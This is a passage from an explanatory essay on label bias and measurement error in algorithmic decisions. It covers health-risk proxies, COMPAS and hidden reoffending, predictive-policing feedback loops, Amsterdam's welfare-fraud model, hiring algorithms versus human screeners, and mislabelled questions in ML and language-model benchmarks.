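The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health need. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) work out when a second proxy can reveal bias in a model. If race affects the number of recorded conditions only through need, and Black and White patients with equal scores have different numbers of conditions, then their needs must differ too. Their needs may also differ when the numbers are the same, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference.

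Health records may miss conditions that people have, since a condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) examined this problem for diabetes in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, using a sample of 18,000 people from a national health survey. Participants had reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes and had also taken a blood test.

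One model predicted diabetes as shown by either a test or a diagnosis, and another predicted a diagnosis alone. Both used age, body mass index, race and ethnicity. The second model underestimated the risk of diabetes for everyone, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. These groups may have less access to doctors, which would leave more of their diabetes undiagnosed. Including race as a feature didn't help, because the model used it to predict who would get a diagnosis.

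If doctors at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied also miss more chronic conditions in Black patients, the true gap in illness is larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions versus 3.8. A model trained on recorded conditions would then still underestimate Black patients' needs, though probably by less than one trained on spending.

### The COMPAS dispute

American courts use risk scores to help make decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of one such tool, COMPAS, in Broward County, Florida. Among people whom the police did not later rearrest, COMPAS had classified Black defendants as high-risk much more often than White defendants. Among those whom the police did rearrest, it had more often classified White defendants as low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

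Critics replied that COMPAS was calibrated, since Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. Several researchers then proved that if rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool can't both be calibrated in this way and have equal error rates.

Suppose the police rearrest 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 300 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 60% of those who will be rearrested, and two thirds of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 150, which is 30% of the 500 who aren't rearrested. In the second group it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 90, which is 13% of the 700 who aren't rearrested.

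Both sides measured errors against rearrest, although the public's concern is new crimes. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova ask how the comparison would change if the police had failed to catch some of the White reoffenders. They use a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large an error in the data would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

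Let α be the share of all White defendants who reoffended without being rearrested. To keep the main calculation simple, Fogliato and colleagues assume that nobody was arrested wrongly and that the record for Black defendants is complete. The second assumption is more reasonable if α stands for the additional reoffending that police miss among White defendants compared with Black ones. The paper's supplement extends the results to cases where the record for Black defendants is incomplete.

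### How hidden reoffending changes the error rates

The calculation starts with four shares of White defendants:

- *n₀* were not rearrested and had a low-risk classification.
- *n₁* were not rearrested and had a high-risk classification.
- *r₀* were rearrested and had a low-risk classification.
- *r₁* were rearrested and had a high-risk classification.

Each hidden reoffender moves from *n₀* to *r₀* or from *n₁* to *r₁*. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders classified as high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders classified as low-risk. Fogliato and colleagues prove that the true rates lie within these bounds:

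(n₁ − α) / (n₀ + n₁ − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ n₁ / (n₀ + n₁ − α)

r₀ / (r₀ + r₁ + α) ≤ true FNR ≤ (r₀ + α) / (r₀ + r₁ + α).

The lower bound in each line applies if all hidden reoffenders were classified as high-risk, and the upper bound if all were classified as low-risk. The share of high-risk classifications that are correct can only rise, from r₁/(n₁ + r₁) to at most (r₁ + α)/(n₁ + r₁), because some apparent false alarms were correct.

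For White defendants in the COMPAS data, the observed FPR was 23% and the observed FNR was 48%. At α = 0.12, the reoffending rate for White defendants would equal the recorded rate for Black defendants. In an illustrative group of 1,000 White defendants, the police rearrested 400. The observed error rates imply that COMPAS classified 208 of these 400 as high risk, and 138 of the other 600. Adding 120 hidden reoffenders gives the following results.

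| Hidden reoffenders classified as high-risk | True FPR | True FNR | Correct high-risk classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| 23% | 23% | 55% | 68% |
| 52% | 16% | 48% | 78% |
| All | 4% | 37% | 95% |

White defendants already had the lower FPR and the higher FNR, so lowering their FPR or raising their FNR widens the corresponding gap with Black defendants. Both gaps widen if COMPAS flagged between 23% and 52% of the hidden reoffenders as high risk. This range is plausible. Within it, COMPAS flagged hidden reoffenders more often than people with no recorded rearrest, but less often than the reoffenders the police caught. Outside this range, one gap widens and the other narrows.

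Fogliato and colleagues find the same pattern in the actual data. At α = 0.12, the true disparities are larger than the observed ones for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders. Equal reoffending rates would therefore not have eliminated the disparities, contrary to what some people had inferred from the mathematical conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

The defence of COMPAS also depends on the label. If α is 0.07, the scores might fail a standard calibration test regardless of how the hidden reoffenders are distributed. If α is 0.04, they fail under some distributions. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make the scores fail if all 20 had a score of 8 out of 10. The observed AUC was about 69% for both groups, but if α is 0.12, the true value for White defendants could be between 51% and 84%.

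These results show only what might be true, because the data don't reveal α. In the illustrative example, α = 0.12 means that the police missed 120 of 520 White reoffenders, or 23%, beyond any they missed among Black defendants. Whether that is realistic depends on the offence. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime. Surveys suggest that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

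Missing arrests can also change which group a model appears to be biased against. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk model from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate White offenders' risk of reoffending. The apparent overestimate would disappear if the police had missed about 1,000 White reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total. Adjusting the model to match the arrest record could then have introduced a bias against Black offenders.

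### Feedback in predictive policing

COMPAS's scores had not necessarily shaped the records used to test it, but predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur, can change the records it is later trained on. Police go where the software predicts crime and record the crimes they find there, and those records influence the next forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated predictive policing with police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its area, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. They estimated where actual drug use occurred by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics.

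Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded crimes were concentrated in a few largely non-White, low-income areas. The algorithm would have sent extra police to those areas. As a result, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of crimes discovered in a targeted area by 20%, and added these crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted difference between targeted and other areas grew over time, even though actual drug use in the simulation had not changed.

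The simulation shows what the published algorithm would do with a heavily skewed record, but it was not a study of PredPol in use. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company replied that it doesn't forecast drug crimes precisely because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The simulation also relies on a national survey to estimate drug use in one city.

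### A numerical example of feedback

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically that feedback can cause problems even if officers correctly record every crime they see. In a simplified version of the argument, a city has two areas. A patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. The city sends out 1,000 patrols a month. It splits them equally in the first month, then in proportion to the crimes recorded in each area the month before.

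| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

The split in month 2 matches the true crime rates. But area B then has more recorded crime, both because its crime rate is slightly higher and because it has more patrols, and the city attributes the whole difference to crime rates. The ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A therefore grows by 10% every month.

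Ensign and colleagues model patrols with an urn of coloured balls instead of monthly totals. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, patrol the area of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the share of balls for the area with the higher rate approaches 100%. If the crime rates are equal, the share settles at a random value that depends on the initial balls, so an unjustified initial difference may never disappear.

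In the urn, old records never lose weight, so the drift can be slow. If each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, area B will not, on average, have twice as many as area A until A has passed 100,000. A system that gives more weight to recent crimes, as PredPol's does, can drift faster.

Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, since reports can come from areas without patrols. Let s be area A's true share of crime, and let κ be the total weighted rate of reported crime divided by the weighted difference between B and A in discovered crime. The long-run share of patrols in A is then

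(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κs].

In the example, s is 10/21. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true rates, κ is 0.105/0.005 = 21, and area B ends up with 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct share of 52.4%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, B gets 62%. However, Lum and Isaac point out that people's willingness to call the police varies between communities, so reports are not a neutral standard.

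Ensign and colleagues also show that changing only the data supplied to the software can prevent the runaway effect. Dividing the recorded crimes in the table by patrols gives about 10% for A and 11% for B in every month, which suggests why this is possible. But the estimate for A becomes less reliable as patrols there become rare. The correction also needs a record of where the police went, and it can't account for officers treating the same behaviour differently in different areas.

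### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to prevent such problems before using a model. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, a task that caseworkers otherwise do. Investigators can check bank statements and visit homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of incorrect applications and avoid bias.

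The city gave journalists unusual access to the project, which they describe in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check used 15 features, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit applications, but not gender, nationality or age. Its training data were 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

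The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The original model looked different under other measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not be | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

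The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but the last shows that a flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the recorded base rates differ. The table implies that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating.

In a first test on real applications, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The model's bias therefore differed from the bias in the caseworkers' current screening, though it may have come from the older investigations used for training.

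The city corrected only the difference by nationality. In the training data, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled as worth investigating and more weight to those labelled as not worth investigating. It did the reverse for Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups. But the gap in wrong flags between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for this.

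### The pilot in Amsterdam

Smart Check then processed nearly 1,600 new applications in a 2023 pilot. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. In November 2023 the city official responsible announced the end of the pilot. The Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives September 2023 as the end date and lists the tool as out of use.

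Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low, since positive cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Raising the cut-off could have fixed this, but the low cut-off does not explain why the bias reversed. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier tests, or the reweighting may have worked only on the data the city used to develop it.

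Chance may also have contributed. Suppose the pilot included 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. That is 22% more women than men, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance nearly one time in five even if the true rates were equal. The pilot's actual numbers may make chance a more or less likely explanation.

The two accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the two could no longer be compared directly. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. In either case, the city returned to a process that was biased against women and Dutch applicants in its own test.

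The pilot is good evidence that passing a fairness test on one set of cases doesn't guarantee fairness on the next. It is weaker evidence about whether a fair welfare model is possible, because the city wanted a single model, trained on doubtful labels, to reduce investigations, correct one bias and replace a human process. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the city's advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

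### Amazon's hiring tool

Why Amazon's abandoned hiring tool penalized the word "women's" is disputed. Biased hiring records are one possible cause, and Isley and colleagues suggested missing information as another. A shortage of women in the training data could also have made the tool's estimates unreliable.

These explanations can be tested in different ways. If the penalty came from missing information, it should shrink when developers add the missing qualifications. If it came from having too few women in the data, adding more applications from women should help, provided that their labels were sound. If it came from biased past decisions, neither change would remove it, and Amazon would have needed a separate measure of ability. Job performance could serve as that measure, but it has a selective labels problem, and managers' ratings of it may contain the same bias. Amazon has not published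 the tool or its training data, so outsiders can't run any of these tests.

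## Comparisons of algorithms with the human decisions they learned from

When Amsterdam ended its welfare pilot, the screening went back to caseworkers who had shown a bias of their own. A model trained on biased decisions may still be less biased than the people who made them, so an institution choosing between the two needs a direct comparison. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, finds few clean comparisons, but in those few the algorithm reduced bias. He suggests that a model could improve on its training data because human decisions are inconsistent as well as biased, and the inconsistency leaves useful information in the record.

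### A biased and inconsistent screener

In Cowgill's model, a screener repeatedly chooses which of two applicants will take a job test. One applicant is of type 1 and passes with probability p₁. The other is of type 0 and passes with a lower probability, p₀. The screener gets a reward r if the chosen applicant passes, but also gets a private satisfaction b from choosing type 0. A random shock η, which averages zero, affects each choice too. It stands for the weather, a sports result or anything else that changes the screener's mood and has nothing to do with the applicants. The screener picks type 1 if

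η > b − r(p₁ − p₀).

If the pass rates are 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is 1 and the bias is 1.7, type 1 gets through only when the shock exceeds 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5. If the shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this happens in about 7% of choices. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it happens about once in 3.5 million choices. These are the expected results of 10,000 choices.

| Standard deviation of the shock | Type 1 tested | Type 1 passed | Type 0 tested | Type 0 passed |
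|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 668 | 401 | 9,332 | 3,733 |
| 6 | 4,013 | 2,408 | 5,987 | 2,395 |

In the second row, 60% of the type 1 applicants who took the test passed, compared with 40% of the others. The screener's moods created a small accidental experiment by randomly changing who got a chance. Unlike random errors in a label, which only obscure the truth, this kind of variation gives the firm results it would otherwise never have seen.

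This works only if the shocks are unrelated to quality. If the screener makes exceptions for type 1 applicants who have something impressive that isn't in the data, the 60% applies only to those exceptions and overstates the quality of type 1 applicants as a whole. Cowgill also concludes that if experts are more consistent than other people but more biased towards their own field, as some research suggests, their decisions may be worse training data.

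### Copying decisions or predicting results

What a model learns from this record depends on the label. The next table uses the second row above, where the shock has a standard deviation of 1.

| Label | Share positive, type 1 | Share positive, type 0 | Type the model selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (tested applicants only) | 60% | 40% | 1 |
| Passed (untested applicants count as failures) | 4% | 37% | 0 |
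| Chosen for the test | 7% | 93% | 0 |

A model trained on the last label copies the screener's decisions without using the test results. It always selects type 0 if the screener chose type 1 in fewer than half of all cases. Even with a standard deviation of 6, where the screener chose type 1 in 40% of cases, the model would never choose it.

Cowgill analyses the middle label, which needs no record of who took the test. It mixes the chance of being tested with the chance of passing. If q is the share of choices that go to type 1, the model learns a value of qp₁ for type 1 and (1 − q)p₀ for type 0. It therefore selects type 1 only if

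q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

The threshold in the example is 40%, which requires a shock with a standard deviation of about 5.9. With a standard deviation of 1, the model sends only type 0 applicants, of whom 40% pass. This is slightly worse than the screener's pass rate of 41.3%, because the model no longer sends the few type 1 applicants whom the screener sent by chance. With a standard deviation of 6, the model sends only type 1 applicants and raises the pass rate from 48% to 60%.

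The threshold falls as the difference in quality grows. If the pass rates were 75% and 5%, a q of just over 6% would be enough. Cowgill describes this as large biases needing only a little noise, which is true of biases that waste a lot of talent but not of a stronger dislike, since raising b makes type 1 selections rarer and so increases the noise required.

Even above the threshold, the correction is incomplete. With a standard deviation of 6, the model learns values of 24.1% and 23.9%, a ratio of almost 1 when the true ratio is 1.5. The model still chooses correctly between these two applicants, but a small advantage on some other feature could put a weaker type 0 applicant ahead. The ratio is right only if q is one half, meaning the screener picks at random, which no real firm does. Training only on tested applicants avoids this distortion if the firm recorded who took the test and some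 type 1 applicants took it.

An algorithm that corrects the screener must disagree with the screener. In Cowgill's model, q is at most one half, so the screener would have made at most half of the algorithm's selections. Developers who look for close agreement with past decisions will therefore tend to avoid the settings where an algorithm could reduce bias most.

### Judges and missing outcomes

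Selective labels make these ideas hard to test on real decisions. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court, so nobody can check whether an algorithm would have been right to release them. Estimating the missing outcome from similar defendants whom judges released is risky, because the judge may have seen something that the data don't contain.

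Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions in New York City. They trained a model on what released defendants went on to do. For the comparison, they relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency.

In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 fail to return to court. Strict judges release 80 of every 100 comparable defendants, and 15 of the 80 fail to return. The algorithm starts with the 90 defendants the lenient judges released and selects for jail the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 6 of those 10 failed to return, only 12 failures remain among the other 80, compared with 15 among the strict judges' 80. The calculation uses only the outcomes of defendants whom the judges released, which are all known.

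This method can test only additional jailing. Simulating a complete change of policy also requires estimating how jailed people would have behaved if released. In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Crime here includes failing to appear in court, the main outcome in New York. The algorithm could do this while also reducing racial disparities. Judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so the researchers checked other outcomes and found that violent crime also fell.

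They also trained a model to copy the judges. Releasing the defendants with the highest predicted chance of release gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. So copying can help if the judges' errors come from inconsistency, although it keeps any bias that the judges share. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe such inconsistency in American courts, both between judges and within one judge's decisions.

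### Interviews assigned by coin toss

With an experiment, researchers can observe the missing outcomes instead of estimating them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports such an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications, with "received an offer" as the label. Applicants whom recruiters had never interviewed counted as failures, as in the middle row of the table of labels.

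The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A virtual coin toss then guaranteed half of the 800 an interview. Recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters working without the algorithm interviewed about 50% of the applicants it had approved. The guarantee added about 30 percentage points, and the remaining applicants had withdrawn. The difference between the two halves shows how well the algorithm's additional choices did:

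pass rate of additional choices = difference in offers / difference in interviews.

With 400 people in each half, the guarantee led to roughly 120 additional interviews. An estimated 37% of the additional interviewees passed, which meant about 44 additional offers. Applicants chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass than those the recruiters had also approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on measures such as lines of code added and deleted.

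The gains came from applicants with unusual backgrounds, including women, racial minorities, people without a referral and graduates of less prestigious colleges. This is strong evidence that the recruiters were missing good people, but weaker evidence for Cowgill's theory about noise. He reports that the largest effects came from applicants whom recruiters seldom chose but judged inconsistently, though the 2020 draft doesn't set out the analysis. A simple regression could recover 70% to 90% of the benefit, so better weighting of a few ordinary features may explain much of the improvement.

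Cowgill also compared the algorithm's weights with its effects on different kinds of applicants, and they often differed in sign. An algorithm can subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters penalized inexperience more. Similarly, the penalty that Amazon's tool gave to the word "women's" doesn't show whether the tool disadvantaged women more than Amazon's recruiters did.

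### Choosing applicants in order to learn

A firm can deliberately interview some applicants because it knows little about people like them, rather than wait for recruiters to make lucky exceptions. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters had rejected about 95% of the applicants based on their résumés alone, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

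The three economists compared two algorithms, both of which predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They trained both only on applicants who had been through an interview, because the alternatives (copying the recruiter's choice, or counting everyone else as a failure) confuse the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality. The first algorithm uses ordinary supervised learning and picks the applicants with the highest predictions. The second gives a bonus for uncertainty:

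score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. For example, if the score is the prediction plus a bonus of twice the uncertainty, a familiar kind of applicant with a prediction of 0.15 and an uncertainty of 0.02 scores 0.19. An unusual applicant with a prediction of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.08 scores 0.26 and gets the interview. The interview's result then enters the training data and reduces the bonus for similar applicants, so a group that does badly loses its advantage.

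| Who selects applicants for interview | Black or Hispanic applicants among those selected | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because many of the people they selected never had an interview. If an algorithm picks 50 theatre graduates and recruiters interviewed only five of them, one hire among the five is counted as ten hires among the 50. This assumes that the recruiters did not choose those five for reasons missing from the data, which is plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers did not.

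Li, Raymond and Bergman checked the result in two other ways. First, among applicants who were interviewed, those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to hiring. The second check used the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were much more generous than others. The applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better than those whom generous ones let through, which suggests that recruiters had no hidden skill at judging applicants. Among borderline applicants, those with high exploration scores were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

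The exploration algorithm was never used in live hiring, so it could learn only from applicants it selected whom recruiters had also interviewed. The 2020 working paper adds a simulation in which applicant quality changes over time. In this simulation, the exploration algorithm detects the changes more effectively than supervised learning does.

The result for supervised learning differs from that of Cowgill's experiment. Both algorithms learned from later results and chose better applicants than recruiters did, but Cowgill's increased the hiring of minorities, while the other cut their share of interviews by more than half. The design of Cowgill's experiment may explain part of the difference, because his algorithm could only add interviews. The two companies' records may also have contained different amounts of useful noise, but neither study measures this well enough to tell.

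### People who see the algorithm's advice

These comparisons treat the algorithm and the human as alternatives, but many employers use them together. In Cowgill's experiment, recruiters agreed with 60% of the algorithm's approvals (excluding withdrawn applications) when they judged applicants independently, and with 85% when they knew its choices. Their ratings added no information to the algorithm's ranking, so deferring to it was reasonable at that company.

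A human reviewer is a weak safeguard against a biased model. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI advice that favoured certain racial groups. Participants selected the groups at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice, but with biased advice they chose the favoured groups up to 90% of the time.

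Algorithmic advice can also reduce people's existing bias. In a field experiment on recruitment, Avery and colleagues found that evaluators rated women lower than men, but that the gap closed when evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. More women also completed their applications when they expected an AI assessment. According to the study, the tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than the process without AI.

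### Biased results and missing people

Later results are a better label than the screener's decision only if someone judges them fairly. In both hiring studies, the main result was an offer or a hire, which other employees of the same company decided. Li, Raymond and Bergman acknowledge this and claim only that algorithms can improve the company's decisions by its own standards.

In Cowgill's theory, suppose biased examiners record a share δ of type 1's successes as failures. The recorded pass rate among tested type 1 applicants is then p₁(1 − δ). In the example, a δ of one third lowers this rate from 60% to 40%, which makes the two types look equally good. If δ is larger, a model selects type 0 no matter how inconsistent the screener was, even if the model is trained only on tested applicants.

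A comparison is somewhat protected from an institution's bias if it uses an outcome that doesn't depend on that institution's opinion. Lines of code, for example, are a crude measure of a programmer's work, but they don't depend on interviewers' opinions. Failure to appear in court depends less on where the police patrol than rearrest does. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, follows applicants into their later employment and finds that an AI assessment predicts it substantially better than human recruiters do. Later employment can be observed even for applicants whom a firm rejects, which eases the selective labels problem. But other employers may share the firm's prejudices, in which case their decisions repeat the bias.

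The other difficulty is that chance lets through the fewest people from the groups that screeners exclude most. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, a firm that makes 200 choices tests about 13 type 1 applicants. If their true pass rate is 60%, the observed rate could easily fall between 33% and 87%, so the firm couldn't be confident that they are better than the others. In the data of Li, Raymond and Bergman, Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires, or fewer than 30 people in more than three years. Cowgill accepts that a record may contain enough noise to correct a bias about college subjects but not one about race or gender.

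Replacing the screener with an algorithm can make this shortage permanent. The algorithm applies its rule consistently, so it doesn't make lucky exceptions, and the next version can learn only from the results of the previous version's choices. Deliberate exploration restores the variation and is more efficient than relying on the effects of mood and weather, but it requires paying for additional interviews. In bail decisions, exploration could also lead to crimes by people whom a judge would otherwise have jailed.

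## Errors in test data and the meaning of a reported score

Random errors in training labels can average out, so a model can become more accurate than the records it learned from. Errors in test labels limit the score, because every disagreement with a wrong label counts as a mistake. If 5% of yes-or-no test labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores about 95%. A larger test set with the same error rate only brings the score closer to 95%.

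The expected score follows from Angluin and Laird's formula for how often a rule disagrees with noisy labels. If a model is right about a share a of cases, a share η of the test labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the score is

η + a(1 − 2η).

When η is 5%, models with true accuracies of 100%, 95% and 90% score 95%, 90.5% and 86%. The scores are too low, but the order of the models is right, and anyone who knows η can calculate the true accuracy a from the score.

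Systematic errors in test labels can reverse the ranking of models. The training and test labels usually come from the same records, so a model can learn a mistake in training and score higher by repeating it in the test. In an invented test of 1,000 cases, 50 have wrong labels.

| Model | Matches among the 950 correct labels | Matches among the 50 wrong labels | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
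| Perfect | 950 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Has learned the errors | 930 | 40 | 97% | 94% |

A developer who sees only the scores would choose the second model.

### An audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated how common such errors are in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. For each collection, they flagged labels that were probably wrong, using a model's predictions on cases it had not trained on. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged case, or at a sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

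On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.12% for a set of quick drawings. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 test images, about 6%. Experts who checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images found a problem with 16% of them, which would bring the total close to 20%. But in more than half of these cases, both the recorded label and another label fitted the picture.

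Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it drastically changed their ranking on the mislabelled images. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th when Northcutt and colleagues used the corrected labels instead of the wrong ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned the systematic errors in the labels. Their method may have exaggerated the reversal, though, because they used a model closely related to ResNet-18 to flag the images and suggest the corrections that human workers then confirmed.

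A reversal like this does not show in the overall score when mislabelled cases are rare. If one model is 5 points better on correctly labelled images and 50 points worse on mislabelled ones, it loses its lead once mislabelled images make up more than an eleventh of the test. According to Northcutt and colleagues, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

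### Language-model benchmarks

Developers compare language models on shared tests called benchmarks. One of the best known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each subject, looking up the original source where they could. Their results, adjusted for the number of questions in each subject, suggest that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. They found problems in 57 of the 100 virology questions, including 33 with a wrong recorded answer. Other questions were unclear, or had several correct options or none.

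Among ten leading models, Llama 3.1 405B was eighth on the full set of virology questions and tied for first on the error-free ones. All ten models' scores rose, from 55–60% to 86–93%. The audit gives a much better estimate of the models' accuracy in virology, but it is little help in ranking them, because only 43 questions remained and the difference between 93% and 91% is a single answer.

In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others. Gema and colleagues consider this possible evidence that the models had memorised the recorded answers. But a faulty question can still have a predictable answer. Many of the law questions, for example, don't specify a country, and a model that answers according to American law will usually match the recorded answer.

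In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks that developers considered too easy to be useful. They gave every question to several language models and inspected each one where at least one model's answer differed from the recorded answer. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong recorded answers. Inspecting only these questions saves a lot of work, but it misses any error in a question where every model gave the recorded answer.

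Cleaning SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, removed 27 of its 300 questions and corrected the answers to 3 more. The average number of mistakes per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so errors in the benchmark had caused 77% of the apparent mistakes. In most of the benchmarks compared before and after cleaning, such errors had caused more than half of the apparent mistakes.

The remaining mistakes were real, but developers had been dismissing them as label noise. One model from 2024 correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this error in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Errors in test data can make a model look worse than it is while hiding a weakness that matters to its users.

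Correcting a benchmark can also move a model a long way in the ranking. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place. The paper's method is to look for questions that unusually many models fail, then have a language model screen them before people review them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged were flawed, but that figure doesn't show how many flawed questions it missed.

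### Coding benchmarks in 2026

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests instead of recorded answers. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a solution that passes tests it can't see. Three software developers checked each task before the release.

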